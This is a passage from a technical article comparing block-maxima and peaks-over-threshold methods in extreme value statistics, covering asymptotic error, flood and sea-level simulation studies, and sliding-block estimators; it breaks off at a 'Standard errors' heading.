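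Ferreira and de Haan caution that the assumption that both methods share the same A can fail when ρ = −1. For example, the logistic distribution, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), has γ = 0 and ρ = −1 for both methods, but A_POT(r) is about −1/r and A_BM(r) is only half that. With ML and blocks of 20, POT still has the smaller bias, −0.013 against −0.017 for BM. With PWM, BM has the smaller bias, −0.014 against −0.017 for POT.

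The ranking for γ does not hold for every quantity. Ferreira and de Haan also computed the bias of high quantiles under PWM and found that, for negative γ, the asymptotic bias of BM approaches zero as ρ rises to zero, while that of POT grows without limit. A negative γ is plausible for scores with a cap, so a developer who needs a high quantile cannot assume that POT will be less biased.

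## Total error at each method's best setting

At equal k, BM has smaller variance but POT has smaller bias, so neither difference alone determines which method estimates γ more accurately. A fairer comparison uses, for each method, the k that minimises its asymptotic mean squared error (AMSE), the large-sample variance plus the squared bias.

### The best k

Suppose that the error of the limiting approximation shrinks as a power of the block size, A(r) = c·r^ρ, with ρ below zero. If V is the asymptotic variance and B the bias multiplier, then

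AMSE(k) = V/k + B²c²(k/n)^(−2ρ).

Raising k shrinks the variance term and enlarges the bias term. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best k:

k* = [V/(−2ρB²c²)]^(1/(1−2ρ)) × n^(−2ρ/(1−2ρ)).

At this k, the squared bias is the variance divided by −2ρ. The two are equal if ρ = −1/2, and the squared bias is half the variance if ρ = −1. The minimum AMSE is (V/k*) × (1 − 2ρ)/(−2ρ). Its square root, the typical size of the error, shrinks at the rate n^(ρ/(1−2ρ)). Ferreira and de Haan derive the same rule without assuming that A is an exact power.

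If we ignore the constants, n = 3,000 gives these values:

| ρ | Best k | Error scale | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | n^(1/2) = 55 | n^(−1/4) = 0.14 | 16 times as much |
| −1 | n^(2/3) = 208 | n^(−1/3) = 0.07 | 8 times as much |
| −2 | n^(4/5) = 605 | n^(−2/5) = 0.04 | 5.7 times as much |

An ordinary average needs only four times the data to halve its error. BM and POT need more because the analyst can use only part of any additional data to raise k, and has to use the rest to reduce bias through longer blocks or a higher threshold. Bücher and Zhou note that many other POT estimators have the same rate, and that under some conditions no estimator can improve on it. They conjecture that other BM estimators also share it, but the theory for BM so far covers only ML and PWM.

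### When one method improves faster

The rate depends on ρ, and ρ_BM and ρ_POT can differ. Bücher and Zhou set out the typical cases:

| Second-order parameters | POT error | BM error | Better rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ_BM = ρ_POT = ρ, from −1 up to but not including 0 | n^(ρ/(1−2ρ)) | n^(ρ/(1−2ρ)) | Neither |
| ρ_BM = −1, ρ_POT below −1 | n^(ρ_POT/(1−2ρ_POT)) | n^(−1/3) | POT |
| ρ_POT = −1, ρ_BM below −1 | n^(−1/3) | n^(ρ_BM/(1−2ρ_BM)) | BM |

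The differences are largest when the data follow one of the limiting distributions exactly. With exponential scores, POT can use all 3,000 observations without bias, and the ML estimate of γ has a standard deviation of 0.018. BM has to balance bias against variance, and the formula for k* gives about 260 blocks, with a root mean squared error of 0.052. With Gumbel scores, BM can use blocks of one observation and has an error of 0.013, while POT does best with about 660 exceedances and an error of 0.048. These figures are rough because they come from applying large-sample formulas to very short blocks and low thresholds, but either method can have about a third of the other's error or less.

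Smaller differences in ρ matter less in a sample of this size. For a Burr distribution with ρ_POT = −2 and ρ_BM = −1, the error scales at n = 3,000 are 0.041 for POT and 0.069 for BM. The ratio between them grows only as n^(1/15), from 1.7 at 3,000 observations to 2.7 at three million, so the constants can easily matter as much as the rates.

Bücher, Volgushev and Zou (2018), in *On Second Order Conditions in the Multivariate Block Maxima and Peak over Threshold Method*, tested the corresponding predictions by simulation. They estimated a measure of how strongly the extremes of two variables occur together, rather than γ, but the same rates apply. They drew 3,000 samples at each of four sample sizes from three models, tried block sizes from 1 to 30 and thresholds from the top 1% to the top 40%, and compared each method's lowest mean squared error. The entries below are BM's lowest error divided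 by POT's.

| Sample size | ρ_BM = ρ_POT = −1 | ρ_BM = −2, ρ_POT = −1 | ρ_BM = −1, ρ_POT = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.21 | 0.23 | 3.25 |
| 2,000 | 1.13 | 0.20 | 3.75 |
| 5,000 | 1.14 | 0.15 | 4.10 |
| 10,000 | 1.09 | 0.12 | 4.76 |

The method with the lower ρ had clearly lower total error even at n = 1,000. In theory, its advantage should grow by about 36% between 1,000 and 10,000 observations. It grew by 46% when that method was POT and by 89% when it was BM, so the theory predicted the direction correctly but the size only approximately.

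### When the rates are equal

For many distributions ρ_BM and ρ_POT are the same, and the constants V and B then decide the ranking. If both methods also share the function A, the sample size cancels and

minimum AMSE(BM) / minimum AMSE(POT) = (B_BM²/B_POT²)^(1/(1−2ρ)) × (V_BM/V_POT)^(−2ρ/(1−2ρ)).

The two exponents add up to 1, so they act as weights on bias and variance. If ρ = −1/2, the weights are equal, and if ρ = −1, variance gets two-thirds of the weight. As ρ approaches zero, almost all the weight falls on bias.

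When γ = 0 and ρ = −1, BM with ML has about 2.8 times the bias multiplier of POT and 0.48 times the variance. The ratio of BM's total error to POT's, each at its best setting, is 7.8^(1/3) × 0.48^(2/3), or about 1.21, where 7.8 is the square of the bias ratio. POT therefore has the lower error. With PWM, BM has 1.7 times the bias multiplier and 0.42 times the variance, so the error ratio is 0.80 and BM has the lower error.

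Dombry and Ferreira compared all four combinations for γ between −1/2 and 1/2 and ρ between −1 and 0. POT with ML had the lowest minimum AMSE throughout. They call it surprising that POT beats BM with ML when BM mostly beats POT with PWM. This happens because POT gains much more from ML than BM does. At γ = 0, switching from PWM to ML lowers both variance and bias for POT. For BM, the same switch lowers the variance from 0.56 to 0.48 but raises the bias multiplier, from 0.56 to 0.70 if ρ = −1.

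The PWM ranking depends on γ. Ferreira and de Haan found that BM had the lower minimum AMSE for negative γ and for positive γ close to zero, and that POT could win only when γ was above about 0.2. Putting the constants into the formula gives these ratios of BM to POT:

| γ | ρ = −1/2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 1.09 | 1.20 |

BM performs worse relative to POT as γ rises because its PWM variance increases about fivefold between γ = 0 and γ = 0.4, while POT's increases only 2.4-fold.

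At γ = 0 and ρ between −1/2 and −1, POT's best k is 2.3 to 2.5 times BM's with ML and about 1.9 times BM's with PWM. This is consistent with POT's higher variance and lower bias at equal k, since extra values reduce its variance more and add less bias.

The developer's sample shows how much the choice of k affects the ranking. Suppose again that γ = 0, ρ = −1/2 and A(20) = 0.1.

| Combination | Root mean squared error at k = 150 | Best k | Root mean squared error at best k |
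|---|---|---|---|
| POT with ML | 0.093 | 276 | 0.085 |
| BM with ML | 0.091 | 118 | 0.090 |
| BM with PWM | 0.090 | 139 | 0.090 |
| POT with PWM | 0.108 | 265 | 0.100 |

With 150 values each, both versions of BM have slightly lower error than POT with ML. At each method's own best k, POT with ML uses the top 9% of scores and BM with ML uses blocks of about 25. POT with ML then has the lowest error, but the difference from either version of BM is only about 5%, and would be only 8 to 10% even with ρ = −1. The best values of k are well above the 55 calculated from the rate alone, because the rate leaves out the constants.

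### High quantiles

Ferreira and de Haan repeated their PWM comparison for high quantiles, such as the developer's once-in-100,000 score. If γ is zero or positive, their limit theorem ranks the two methods as it does for estimating γ, because far enough into the tail, the error in γ contributes much more to the quantile error than the errors in location and scale do.

The developer's target is not that far out by the standards of the theorem, which requires the logarithm of 1/(rp) to be small compared with √k. With k = 150, the logarithm is 8.5 and √k is 12.2. Errors in the scale therefore still matter, and in the earlier ML calculation they brought the two methods closer together.

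If γ is negative, the high quantile approaches the upper endpoint of the distribution, and errors in all the fitted parameters contribute to its error even asymptotically. Ferreira and de Haan again found that BM had the lower minimum AMSE over a large range of γ and ρ. They found an irregular pattern near γ = −0.2, where the bias of POT changed sign. The order of the two methods' best k also changed when γ was small and ρ was close to zero. Their ratio fell below one, which, given the paper's bias results, means that POT needed fewer values than BM.

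This reversal depends on their finding that the bias of POT grows without limit as ρ approaches zero, which looks doubtful. When ρ = 0, the departure from the limit has the same effect as a small change in γ, and a GP fit can absorb such a change as well as a GEV fit can. For a level close to the upper limit, deriving the bias of POT directly from the second-order condition gives A(n/k)σ/γ² times

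[(1 − γ)(2 − γ) + γρ]/[(1 − γ − ρ)(2 − γ − ρ)] − γ/(γ + ρ).

This expression approaches zero as ρ does. For γ = −0.2 and ρ = −1/2 it equals 0.31, against 0.43 for BM, so POT has the smaller bias here too. BM could still have the lower total error with PWM because its variance is lower. But the reversed order of the best k may come from a mismatch in how the two bias formulas were scaled, so the developer should not rely on it.

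### How far the ranking applies

All these results assume independent observations, which suits the developer's scores but not most rainfall or river data. They also cover a limited range of tails and may not apply to a score with a hard cap.

The assumption that both methods share the same A matters more for the developer. In the logistic example, A_BM is half the size of A_POT, which multiplies the ratio of minimum AMSE by (1/4)^(1/3), or 0.63. The ML ratio therefore falls from 1.21 to 0.76. With 3,000 logistic scores, BM with ML would have a root mean squared error of about 0.052 at its best k, against 0.060 for POT with ML. POT with ML has the lowest error throughout the published comparison, but BM with ML does better on this common distribution, whose γ and ρ are inside the stated range.

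At the other end of the range, where ρ = 0, the ratio becomes 1, because only bias matters there and all four combinations have the same bias multiplier. Normal scores have ρ = 0, so changing the method does little to reduce the error.

An analyst also cannot know the best k, because it depends on c, ρ and γ. If ρ = −1/2, using twice or half the best k raises the root mean squared error by 12%. If ρ = −1, half the best k raises it by 19% and twice the best k by 29%. These increases are larger than the 5 to 10% difference between POT with ML and BM at γ = 0. An analyst who can choose k well for only one method should probably use that method. Rules for choosing k from the data add errors that the AMSE comparison leaves out.

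The best k for a point estimate is too large for an ordinary confidence interval. If ρ = −1/2, the bias at k* is as large as the standard deviation, so a nominal 95% interval that ignores bias contains the true γ only about 83% of the time. If ρ = −1, it contains γ about 89% of the time. Oorschot and Zhou avoid this problem in their theory for a related BM estimator by requiring k to grow more slowly than the best rate, which makes the bias negligible compared with the standard deviation. A developer who reports an upper bound on risk may therefore prefer a smaller k than one who wants the most accurate single estimate.

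### Why both methods are called more efficient

Authors cite these results to support opposite conclusions. Neves and Xu describe the contest between the methods as "more often than not won by the POT", citing Bücher and Zhou. *Parametric and nonparametric probability distribution estimators of sample maximum* (2021) calls BM "theoretically efficient" and cites Ferreira and de Haan.

Both claims have support, but from different comparisons. An author who calls BM more efficient may mean that it has lower variance at equal k, or lower total error with PWM, the only fitting method Ferreira and de Haan studied. An author who calls POT more efficient may mean that it has lower total error with ML.

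Bücher and Zhou report both results, so citing them as evidence that POT is generally better leaves out one of the two. They conclude that either method may be better, depending on the process that generates the data.

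## Simulation studies of flood and sea-level estimation

Hydrologists and coastal engineers compared the two methods decades before theorists worked out the bias of BM. They use one-year blocks, so BM keeps one value per year, while POT keeps every peak above the threshold. Much of the disagreement between their studies comes from differences in the number of exceedances per year they used for POT.

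Most of the flood studies use a single model that suits both methods. Exceedances of a threshold t arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and the excesses follow a GP distribution H. For any x above t, the year's maximum is at most x when no exceedance passes x, which has probability

exp{−λ[1 − H(x − t)]}.

Substituting the GP formula gives a GEV distribution with the same γ. Both limiting formulas are then exact, so neither method has approximation bias.

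### Exceedances per year

In the simplest version of this model, with γ fixed at zero, Cunnane found that the two methods perform equally well at 1.65 exceedances a year. *A comparative simulation study of the annual maxima and the peaks-over-threshold methods* (Caires, 2009) reviews later studies of the same case, which found values as high as 2.

Caires wrote the study for the Dutch government, which has to estimate sea and river conditions with return periods of up to 10,000 years from records of 5 to 120 years. In the first of the study's two parts, Caires drew maxima directly from GEV distributions and excesses directly from GP distributions. The simulations covered γ from −0.3 to 0.1 and records of 10 to 200 years, with five exceedances a year and 100,000 samples for each setting. Comparing records of different lengths also gives results for fewer exceedances a year. For example, comparing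 100 exceedances with 50 annual maxima amounts to using two exceedances a year.

The table shows the root mean squared error of γ.

| Values kept | PWM, γ = −0.3 | PWM, γ = 0 | ML, γ = −0.3 | ML, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM, 50 maxima | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| POT, 50 exceedances (1 a year) | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| POT, 100 exceedances (2 a year) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| POT, 250 exceedances (5 a year) | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

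BM has the lower error in every column of the table when sample sizes are equal, and POT does when there are five exceedances a year. With two a year, the result depends on the fitting method. BM has a slightly lower error with PWM, while with ML the two methods tie at γ = 0 and POT has the lower error at γ = −0.3. Caires concludes in the summary that POT is more accurate with "two or more" exceedances a year, but describes the errors at exactly two as comparable in the detailed discussion, which fits the table better.

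The asymptotic variances predict almost the same break-even, calculated as POT's variance constant divided by BM's. With ML, it stays near 2 for γ between −0.2 and 0.2. With PWM, it falls as the tail gets heavier, from 3.1 at γ = −0.2 to 2.4 at γ = 0, 1.6 at γ = 0.2 and 1.1 at γ = 0.4.

The break-even also explains the theoretical ranking by total error at γ = 0. POT has the lower total error with ML, where the ratio of its best k to BM's is above the break-even of 2.1, while BM has the lower total error with PWM, where the ratio is below the break-even of 2.4.

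### Tail shape and fitting method

In *Comparison of annual maximum series and partial duration series methods*, Madsen, Rasmussen and Rosbjerg (1997) compared errors in estimates of the T-year flood under ML, PWM and the method of moments, which fits a distribution by matching simple summaries, such as its mean and variance, to those of the data. With ML, POT had the lower error. With PWM and the method of moments, POT was generally better for heavy tails and BM for tails with an upper limit. The paper writes the shape parameter with the opposite sign to γ. Ferreira and de Haan mention only the dependence on γ when they summarise this work, which makes the results look more favourable to BM than they are.

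The break-even numbers may explain why the ranking changed with γ under PWM but not under ML. With PWM, POT needs 1.6 exceedances a year to break even at γ = 0.2 and 3.1 at γ = −0.2, so two a year are enough in the first case but not in the second. With ML, the break-even number hardly depends on γ.

BM with ML also performs poorly on short records. UCAR's *Generalized MLE per Martins and Stedinger*, a set of reading-group slides from a US atmospheric research organisation, describes estimating the 100-year flood from samples of 10 to 50 values. In the first part of Caires, ML fits to ten annual maxima had errors above 1,000% for the 10,000-year level at every γ. ML fits to the 50 POT exceedances from the same ten years had errors of 29% to 266%.

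Madsen and colleagues ended up recommending different combinations for different tails:

- for heavy tails, POT with the method of moments;
- for γ close to zero, POT with exponential excesses;
- for moderately negative γ, BM with the method of moments;
- for strongly negative γ, POT with ML.

They preferred POT overall because heavy tails are by far the most common in hydrology. That reason does not apply to capped scores.

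Madsen, Pearson and Rosbjerg (1997) extended the comparison to regional estimates, for which hydrologists pool the records of several rivers. POT was again more accurate in simulated regions whose rivers differed from one another to a realistic degree.

Two other studies found little difference between the methods. Wang (1991), in *The POT model described by the generalized Pareto distribution*, used PWM to examine how raising the threshold affects estimates of high quantiles. According to Ferreira and de Haan, POT and BM were equally efficient. Because ML can give absurd values of γ in small samples, Martins and Stedinger (2001), in *Generalized maximum likelihood Pareto-Poisson estimators for partial duration series*, added a prior distribution that makes such values unlikely. The two methods then estimated flood quantiles with the same precision. The number of exceedances per year hardly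 mattered, so a year of POT data gave about as much information about the 100-year flood as a year of BM data.

The large-sample ML formulas support this even without a prior, though it may seem to conflict with the importance of exceedances per year in Caires's results. At γ = 0, going from one exceedance a year to five reduces the standard deviation of the γ estimate by 55%, but that of the 100-year flood estimate by only about 15%. Lowering the threshold adds data but also lengthens the extrapolation, from 4.6 to 6.2 scale units. With five exceedances a year, POT's standard deviation for the 100-year flood is only about 10% below BM's.

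Ferreira and de Haan cite Martins and Stedinger (2001), *Historical information in a generalized Maximum Likelihood Framework*, for a different result. Martins and Stedinger found that adding floods from before regular measurement began improved both methods by about the same amount on average. The methods may still have differed in accuracy without those floods.

### A more realistic simulation

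The second part of Caires replaced independent draws with three-hourly series that resemble wave measurements. Each value depended on earlier ones, as in a published model of Atlantic wave heights, and the monthly means and standard deviations came from a North Sea buoy. BM used the annual maxima, while POT used only the peak of each storm because successive values in a storm are not independent.

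An automatic rule chose the POT threshold by trying sample sizes from 10 to 300 peaks and picking the one around which the estimates varied least. The table gives the root mean squared error of the PWM estimates of the 10,000-year level, as a percentage of the true level.

| Years of data | BM, γ = −0.25 | POT, γ = −0.25 | BM, γ = 0 | POT, γ = 0 | BM, γ = 0.1 | POT, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
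| 10 | 31 | 6 | 104 | 44 | 183 | 91 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 68 | 31 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 20 | 13 | 34 | 21 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 13 | 11 | 26 | 16 |

Each entry comes from only 100 simulated series. When Caires repeated the case γ = 0 with 1,000 series, BM's error for ten years of data rose from 104% to 162%, but the ranking stayed the same.

POT does much better with short records, but in the column for γ = −0.25, BM is already ahead at 100 years. This contradicts Caires's conclusion that POT is always preferable below 200 years. At 200 years, POT's errors are about two-thirds of BM's at γ = 0.1 but closer to nine-tenths at γ = 0, although Caires reports a ratio of about two-thirds for γ above −0.1.

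The claim that the methods perform similarly beyond about 200 years comes from this narrowing gap, although no simulated record was longer than 200 years. The threshold rule explains part of the narrowing, because its limit of 300 peaks allows POT at most 1.5 exceedances a year in a 200-year record, which is below the usual break-even rate. POT also had a bias that did not shrink with more data. At γ = 0, it underestimated the 10,000-year level by 6 to 7% on average with both 100-year and 200-year records.

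The first part of the study had no such limit, and POT was still proportionally more accurate there at 200 years, although both errors, and so the difference between them, had become small. In theory, with five exceedances a year and γ = 0, the PWM estimate of γ has a standard deviation about 1.45 times as large with BM as with POT, whatever the record length. The simulated errors at 200 years, 0.05 for BM and 0.04 for POT, are consistent with this ratio if we allow for rounding.

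Ferreira and de Haan cite Caires as finding that BM has lower errors than POT with more than 200 years of data. Caires, however, describes the errors as similar, and with 200 years of data POT still had the lower error for the 10,000-year level at γ = 0 and γ = 0.1.

### Drawing data from the fitted model

When a simulation draws its data from the fitted model, there is no approximation bias, so POT can use fifty exceedances a year instead of five without making the estimates worse. Such a simulation can measure sampling error accurately, but it cannot show how low an analyst should set the threshold or how short the blocks should be.

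The exact distributions in the first part of Caires also make POT look better because the GEV and GP distributions describe different sea conditions. At γ = 0, the true 4,000-year level is 8.29 in the BM simulations and 9.90 in the POT simulations, and each method's percentage error is relative to its own true level. With 50 years of data and PWM, the errors are 49% for BM and 32% for POT. If both errors are taken relative to 9.90, BM's falls to 41%, which roughly halves the gap.

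In the second part, the choice of benchmark favours BM. The dependent series were too complicated for an exact calculation, so Caires fitted a GEV distribution to 100,000 simulated annual maxima and treated the result as the truth. For the series with an intended γ of −0.3, this fit gave −0.25. With 200 years of data, BM's bias in γ relative to the fitted value was zero and POT's was −0.09. Relative to −0.3, the biases would be 0.05 and −0.04, about equally large. The comparison of return levels is more reliable, because the fitted 10,000-year levels were within about 2% of those observed in the 100,000 simulated years.

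The table above uses series whose individual values follow GEV distributions. Caires also tested series from gamma and beta distributions, and with these BM did slightly worse relative to POT. For the gamma series, whose γ is close to zero, the errors at 200 years were 12% for BM and 9% for POT.

Van den Brink and colleagues, in a study that Caires reviews, used storm surges from a climate model. They divided 7,540 simulated years into 65 records of 116 years and used ML to estimate the 10,000-year surge from each. They preferred BM because they found no objective way to choose a threshold from a single record. This difficulty does not arise when the simulated excesses follow a GP distribution exactly, because every threshold is then equally valid.

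### From years of data to 3,000 scores

The developer's problem is similar in scale to Caires's when measured in blocks. The developer has 150 blocks of 20 scores, and about one block in 5,000 contains a once-in-100,000 score. Caires simulated 100 and 200 years of data and estimated 4,000-year and 10,000-year levels. At γ = 0, maximum likelihood estimates of the 4,000-year level from block maxima had an error of 2.7 scale units with 100 maxima and 1.7 with 200. The large-sample formula gave about 2.0 for the developer's 150 maxima, which is between those two errors, so the formula seems adequate at this sample size.

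The results for negative γ are also relevant to capped scores. With 250 exceedances and γ = −0.3, POT's error for the 10,000-year level was 9% with ML and 18% with PWM. Caires recommends PWM for the Dutch data, partly because it is more robust in short records. But a developer with a few hundred exceedances and a capped score has good reason to prefer ML.

ML can still fail for numerical reasons. With 200 maxima and γ = −0.3, Caires's GEV fits failed 1.4% of the time when the scale parameter was 1, and 27% when it was 0.09 and the location was also different. Changing the units or the zero point should not affect whether an ML estimate exists, so the search algorithm probably caused the failures. Standardising the data before fitting should help.

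The number of exceedances per block is harder to apply to the developer's sample. A year of three-hourly measurements contains 2,920 values, almost as many as that entire sample, so five storm peaks a year are a tiny fraction of the data, and the GP formula may describe them well. In the developer's sample, five exceedances per block of 20 would be 750 scores, the top quarter of all outputs.

The developer can also shorten the blocks, unlike a hydrologist with annual maxima. With blocks of 20 or fewer scores, the GEV and GP formulas cannot both be exact, so the model behind most of the flood studies no longer applies. A simulation for the developer would need to draw independent scores from several plausible distributions and vary both the block size and the threshold.

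## Sliding blocks

BM's result with disjoint blocks depends partly on where the block boundaries fall. Among the twelve made-up scores, BM discarded 88 but would have kept it if the first block had started one score later. Sliding blocks avoid this arbitrary choice by using every possible block position.

The procedure has three steps.

1. Take the maximum of observations 1 to r, then of observations 2 to r + 1, and so on to the end of the sample. This gives n − r + 1 maxima.
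2. Fit the GEV distribution to all of them, using the same formulas as for independent maxima.
3. Calculate standard errors with a method that allows for the overlap.

With r = 3, the twelve scores (31, 47, 22, 88, 93, 40, 35, 18, 29, 61, 54, 76) give ten sliding maxima:

47, 88, 93, 93, 93, 40, 35, 61, 61, 76.

Disjoint blocks gave only 47, 93, 35 and 76. The sliding maxima also include 88, 61 and 40. Among the sliding maxima, 93 appears three times because it is the highest score in every window that contains it. The last score, 76, appears once because only one window contains it. In the developer's sample, this edge effect reduces the influence of only the first 19 and last 19 of the 3,000 scores.

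The developer gets 2,981 sliding maxima from blocks of 20, but most of them are repeats. Two neighbouring windows cover 21 scores between them, and their maxima differ only if the highest of the 21 is at one end, which has probability 2/21. On average, then, the 2,981 maxima contain about 285 different values. These include about 135 of the 150 highest scores, compared with 96 for disjoint blocks.

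Each of the 285 values is the highest score in a stretch that overlaps the stretches around it. Neighbouring maxima therefore carry much of the same information, so the 285 values together provide less information than 285 independent maxima would.

### Why the variance falls

The developer can place disjoint blocks of 20 in 20 ways, depending on where the first block starts. Each way gives 149 or 150 maxima, and the sliding sample pools all 20 sets. An average over the sliding maxima is therefore almost the same as the average of the 20 disjoint-block averages. These 20 averages have nearly equal variances, so averaging them cannot increase the variance, and reduces it unless they are perfectly correlated.

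The size of the reduction depends on how the correlation between two maxima changes with their overlap. Let ξ be the distance between the starts of two windows, divided by r, so that the windows share a fraction 1 − ξ of their observations. If Z₁ and Z₂ are the rescaled maxima, the probability that Z₁ ≤ x and Z₂ ≤ y approaches

G(x)^ξ × G(y)^ξ × G(min(x, y))^(1−ξ).

The first two factors come from the observations that belong to only one window, and the third comes from the observations they share. For any suitable function h of a maximum, the variance of its average is then approximately

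- Var[h(Z)]/k for disjoint blocks;
- (2/k) ∫₀¹ Cov[h(Z₁), h(Z₂)] dξ for sliding blocks.

The factor of 2 arises because each window overlaps others on both sides. Both formulas contain k = n/r, the number of disjoint blocks, rather than the much larger number of sliding maxima.

The covariance equals the variance at ξ = 0, where the two windows coincide, and falls to zero at ξ = 1, where they no longer overlap. Between these points it never rises above the straight line joining the two values and normally falls below it, which is why sliding blocks bring a gain. If the covariance followed the line exactly, the integral would be half the variance and sliding blocks would gain nothing.

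The idea grew out of research on the extremal index, which measures how strongly extremes cluster in dependent data. Drees and Neblung (2020), in *Asymptotics for sliding blocks estimators of rare events*, trace one version to a 2004 textbook. Robert, Segers and Ferro (2008), in *A Sliding Blocks Estimator for the Extremal Index*, then worked out the variances for another version, which uses the share of block maxima at or below a given level. If w is the average number of observations per block above that level and the observations are independent, k times the variance of this share approaches

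- e^(−w)(1 − e^(−w)) for disjoint blocks;
- (2/w)e^(−w)[1 − (1 + w)e^(−w)] for sliding blocks.

| Share of block maxima above the level | w | Reduction in variance from sliding |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 1% |
| 63% | 1 | 16% |
| 95% | 3 | 44% |

Most of the gain from sliding blocks comes from the lower maxima. A very high score is usually the maximum of its block wherever the boundaries fall, so moving the boundaries adds copies of that score but little information. The lower maxima depend much more on where the boundaries fall, and sliding the blocks averages out this randomness.

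Robert and colleagues also show that, in large samples, the disjoint estimate of this share equals the sliding estimate plus uncorrelated noise, so no weighted average of the two can improve on the sliding estimate. They simulated 10,000 series of 10,000 values for each of several degrees of clustering, and sliding blocks gave lower standard errors for the extremal index at every block size from 25 to 400.

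### The gain for heavy tails

Bücher and Segers (2018), in *Inference for Heavy Tailed Stationary Time Series Based on Sliding Blocks*, calculated how much sliding blocks reduce the variance when the two-parameter Fréchet model is fitted by maximum likelihood. The asymptotic variance of the estimator of γ falls from 0.608γ² with disjoint blocks to 0.495γ² with sliding blocks, a reduction of more than 18%. The reduction is the same for every positive γ, and for dependent as well as independent observations if the dependence fades quickly enough.

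The developer's 2,981 overlapping maxima would then give as much information about γ as roughly 184 independent maxima. The standard deviation of the estimate would be about 10% lower than with disjoint blocks. To match that lower standard deviation, the Hill estimator would need about 303 exceedances instead of 247.

The reduction in variance depends on the quantity being estimated. For γ = 1, it is 11% for the level that one block maximum in 50 exceeds and 15% for the level that one in 5,000 exceeds. For any smooth function of the two fitted parameters, it is between about 6% and 36%.

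Sliding blocks do not change the asymptotic bias. A sliding maximum, like a disjoint one, is the largest of r successive observations, so its distribution differs from the limiting distribution in the same way. Because the bias is the same and the variance is lower, the best blocks are slightly longer. In the formulas for total error, the best k falls by 10% if ρ = −1/2 and by 7% if ρ = −1, and the lowest root mean squared error falls by 5% and 7%, respectively.

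Bücher and Segers checked the theory with 3,000 simulated samples of 1,000 observations for each model. The values came from Fréchet, Pareto and absolute Student's t distributions. The observations were independent in half of the models, while in the rest each value was the larger of half the previous value and half a new draw. Block sizes ran from 2 to 50, and the Hill estimator used as many exceedances as there were disjoint blocks. Sliding blocks had a lower mean squared error than disjoint blocks in every case because their variance was lower. The Hill estimator still did better than sliding blocks on independent Pareto data, where it is unbiased.

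With sliding blocks, the estimates also changed more smoothly with the block size. When r rises from 20 to 21, the boundary after the 100th disjoint block moves by 100 places, so many of the later blocks contain almost entirely different scores. Each sliding window gains only one score, which becomes the maximum with probability 1/21. A developer who plots the estimate against r to look for bias will see less random variation with sliding blocks.

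The sliding-block estimate still depends on the order of the scores, which is arbitrary when the outputs are independent. Estimators that use every subset of r scores remove this dependence. *Extreme Value Analysis based on Blockwise Top-Two Order Statistics* (2025) uses the two largest values in each sliding block.

### The gain for a full GEV fit

The Fréchet model does not suit the developer's capped scores, but the same covariance integral can be used to calculate how much sliding blocks improve a full GEV fit by maximum likelihood. At γ = 0, they reduce the asymptotic variance of the γ estimate by about 17%, from 0.48 to 0.40. With 150 blocks of 20, the standard deviation falls from 0.056 to about 0.052.

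This small improvement narrows the gap with POT, which has no blocks and so cannot gain from sliding. At γ = 0 and with the same A for both methods, sliding blocks reduce POT's advantage in root mean squared error under ML from about 5% to less than 1% if ρ = −1/2, and from about 10% to about 4% if ρ = −1. The remaining differences are too small to matter much in practice.

Bücher and Zanger (2021) studied GEV fits with PWM in *On the Disjoint and Sliding Block Maxima Method*. They prove that sliding blocks never give a larger asymptotic variance than disjoint blocks for the location, scale or shape. In their simulations, the improvement was large for negative γ and small for positive γ. This fits the earlier calculation for individual levels, since sliding mostly helps with the lower maxima, and a GEV distribution with negative γ has a longer lower tail and a shorter upper one.

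The main simulation used observations from a generalized Pareto distribution, with γ from −0.4 to 0.4, in 10 to 100 blocks of 90 observations each. Sliding blocks estimated γ with lower mean squared error than disjoint blocks whenever γ was zero or negative, and the gains were largest in small samples. Disjoint blocks sometimes did better when γ was positive and the sample was small.

The problem with positive γ comes mostly from how PWM uses ranks. Ranking the maxima amounts to comparing every pair, and two overlapping windows often share a maximum, which biases the comparison. The effect vanishes in large samples. Bücher and Zanger tested a version that compares only non-overlapping windows. It mostly solved the problem but took much longer to compute.

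*Limit theorems for non-degenerate U-statistics of block maxima for time series* (Bücher and Staud, 2023) extended the variance result to a class of statistics that average over pairs or larger groups of maxima. The class includes the sample variance and Kendall's tau, a rank-based measure of how two variables move together.

### Seasonal data

Sliding blocks seem unsuitable for data such as summer temperatures. If an analyst joins the summers of successive years into one series, many windows combine the end of one summer with the start of the next. The days in such a window are not all consecutive, and its maximum may not have the same distribution as a single summer's maximum.

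Bücher and Zanger show that the method still works in large samples, provided different summers are independent and the distribution stays the same within and between them. If a window takes a fraction ξ of its days from one summer and the rest from the next, the probability that its maximum is at most x is approximately G(x)^ξ × G(x)^(1−ξ) = G(x), as for a complete summer.

When seasons are joined, the variance with sliding blocks is again no larger than with disjoint blocks. The bias may differ, because a window that spans two seasons breaks up the dependence between successive days, but the difference was small in simulations. If the observations are independent, joining the seasons changes nothing.

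### When sliding blocks gain nothing

Drees and Neblung compared sliding and disjoint blocks for statistics computed from exceedances within blocks, as in many POT methods for dependent data. They proved that the sliding version has an asymptotic variance no larger than the disjoint version's if the series is stationary (its joint distribution does not change over time) and the scaled variances of both versions converge.

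In practice, the analyst usually has to divide the block statistic by the observed number of exceedances. The inequality then requires several further conditions:

- The block statistic is bounded and never changes sign.
- Its suitably scaled average converges.
- The expected number of exceedances per block shrinks to zero.
- Dependence between distant observations fades fast enough.

There are also technical limits on the growth of the block length.

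The two variances are sometimes equal, which the inequality allows. Drees and Neblung compared three common estimators of the extremal index, based on disjoint blocks, sliding blocks and counts of runs of exceedances, and found that all three had the same limiting distribution. *Asymptotic expansions for blocks estimators* (2023) likewise finds that the sliding and disjoint statistics differ only by an amount of order 1/r when exceedances are rare within a block.

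These results are consistent with the gains that Robert and colleagues found. If blocks rarely contain an exceedance, w is close to zero and the two variance formulas agree. This does not happen with BM, because every block has a maximum and many maxima are at levels where w is 1 or more.

### Standard errors

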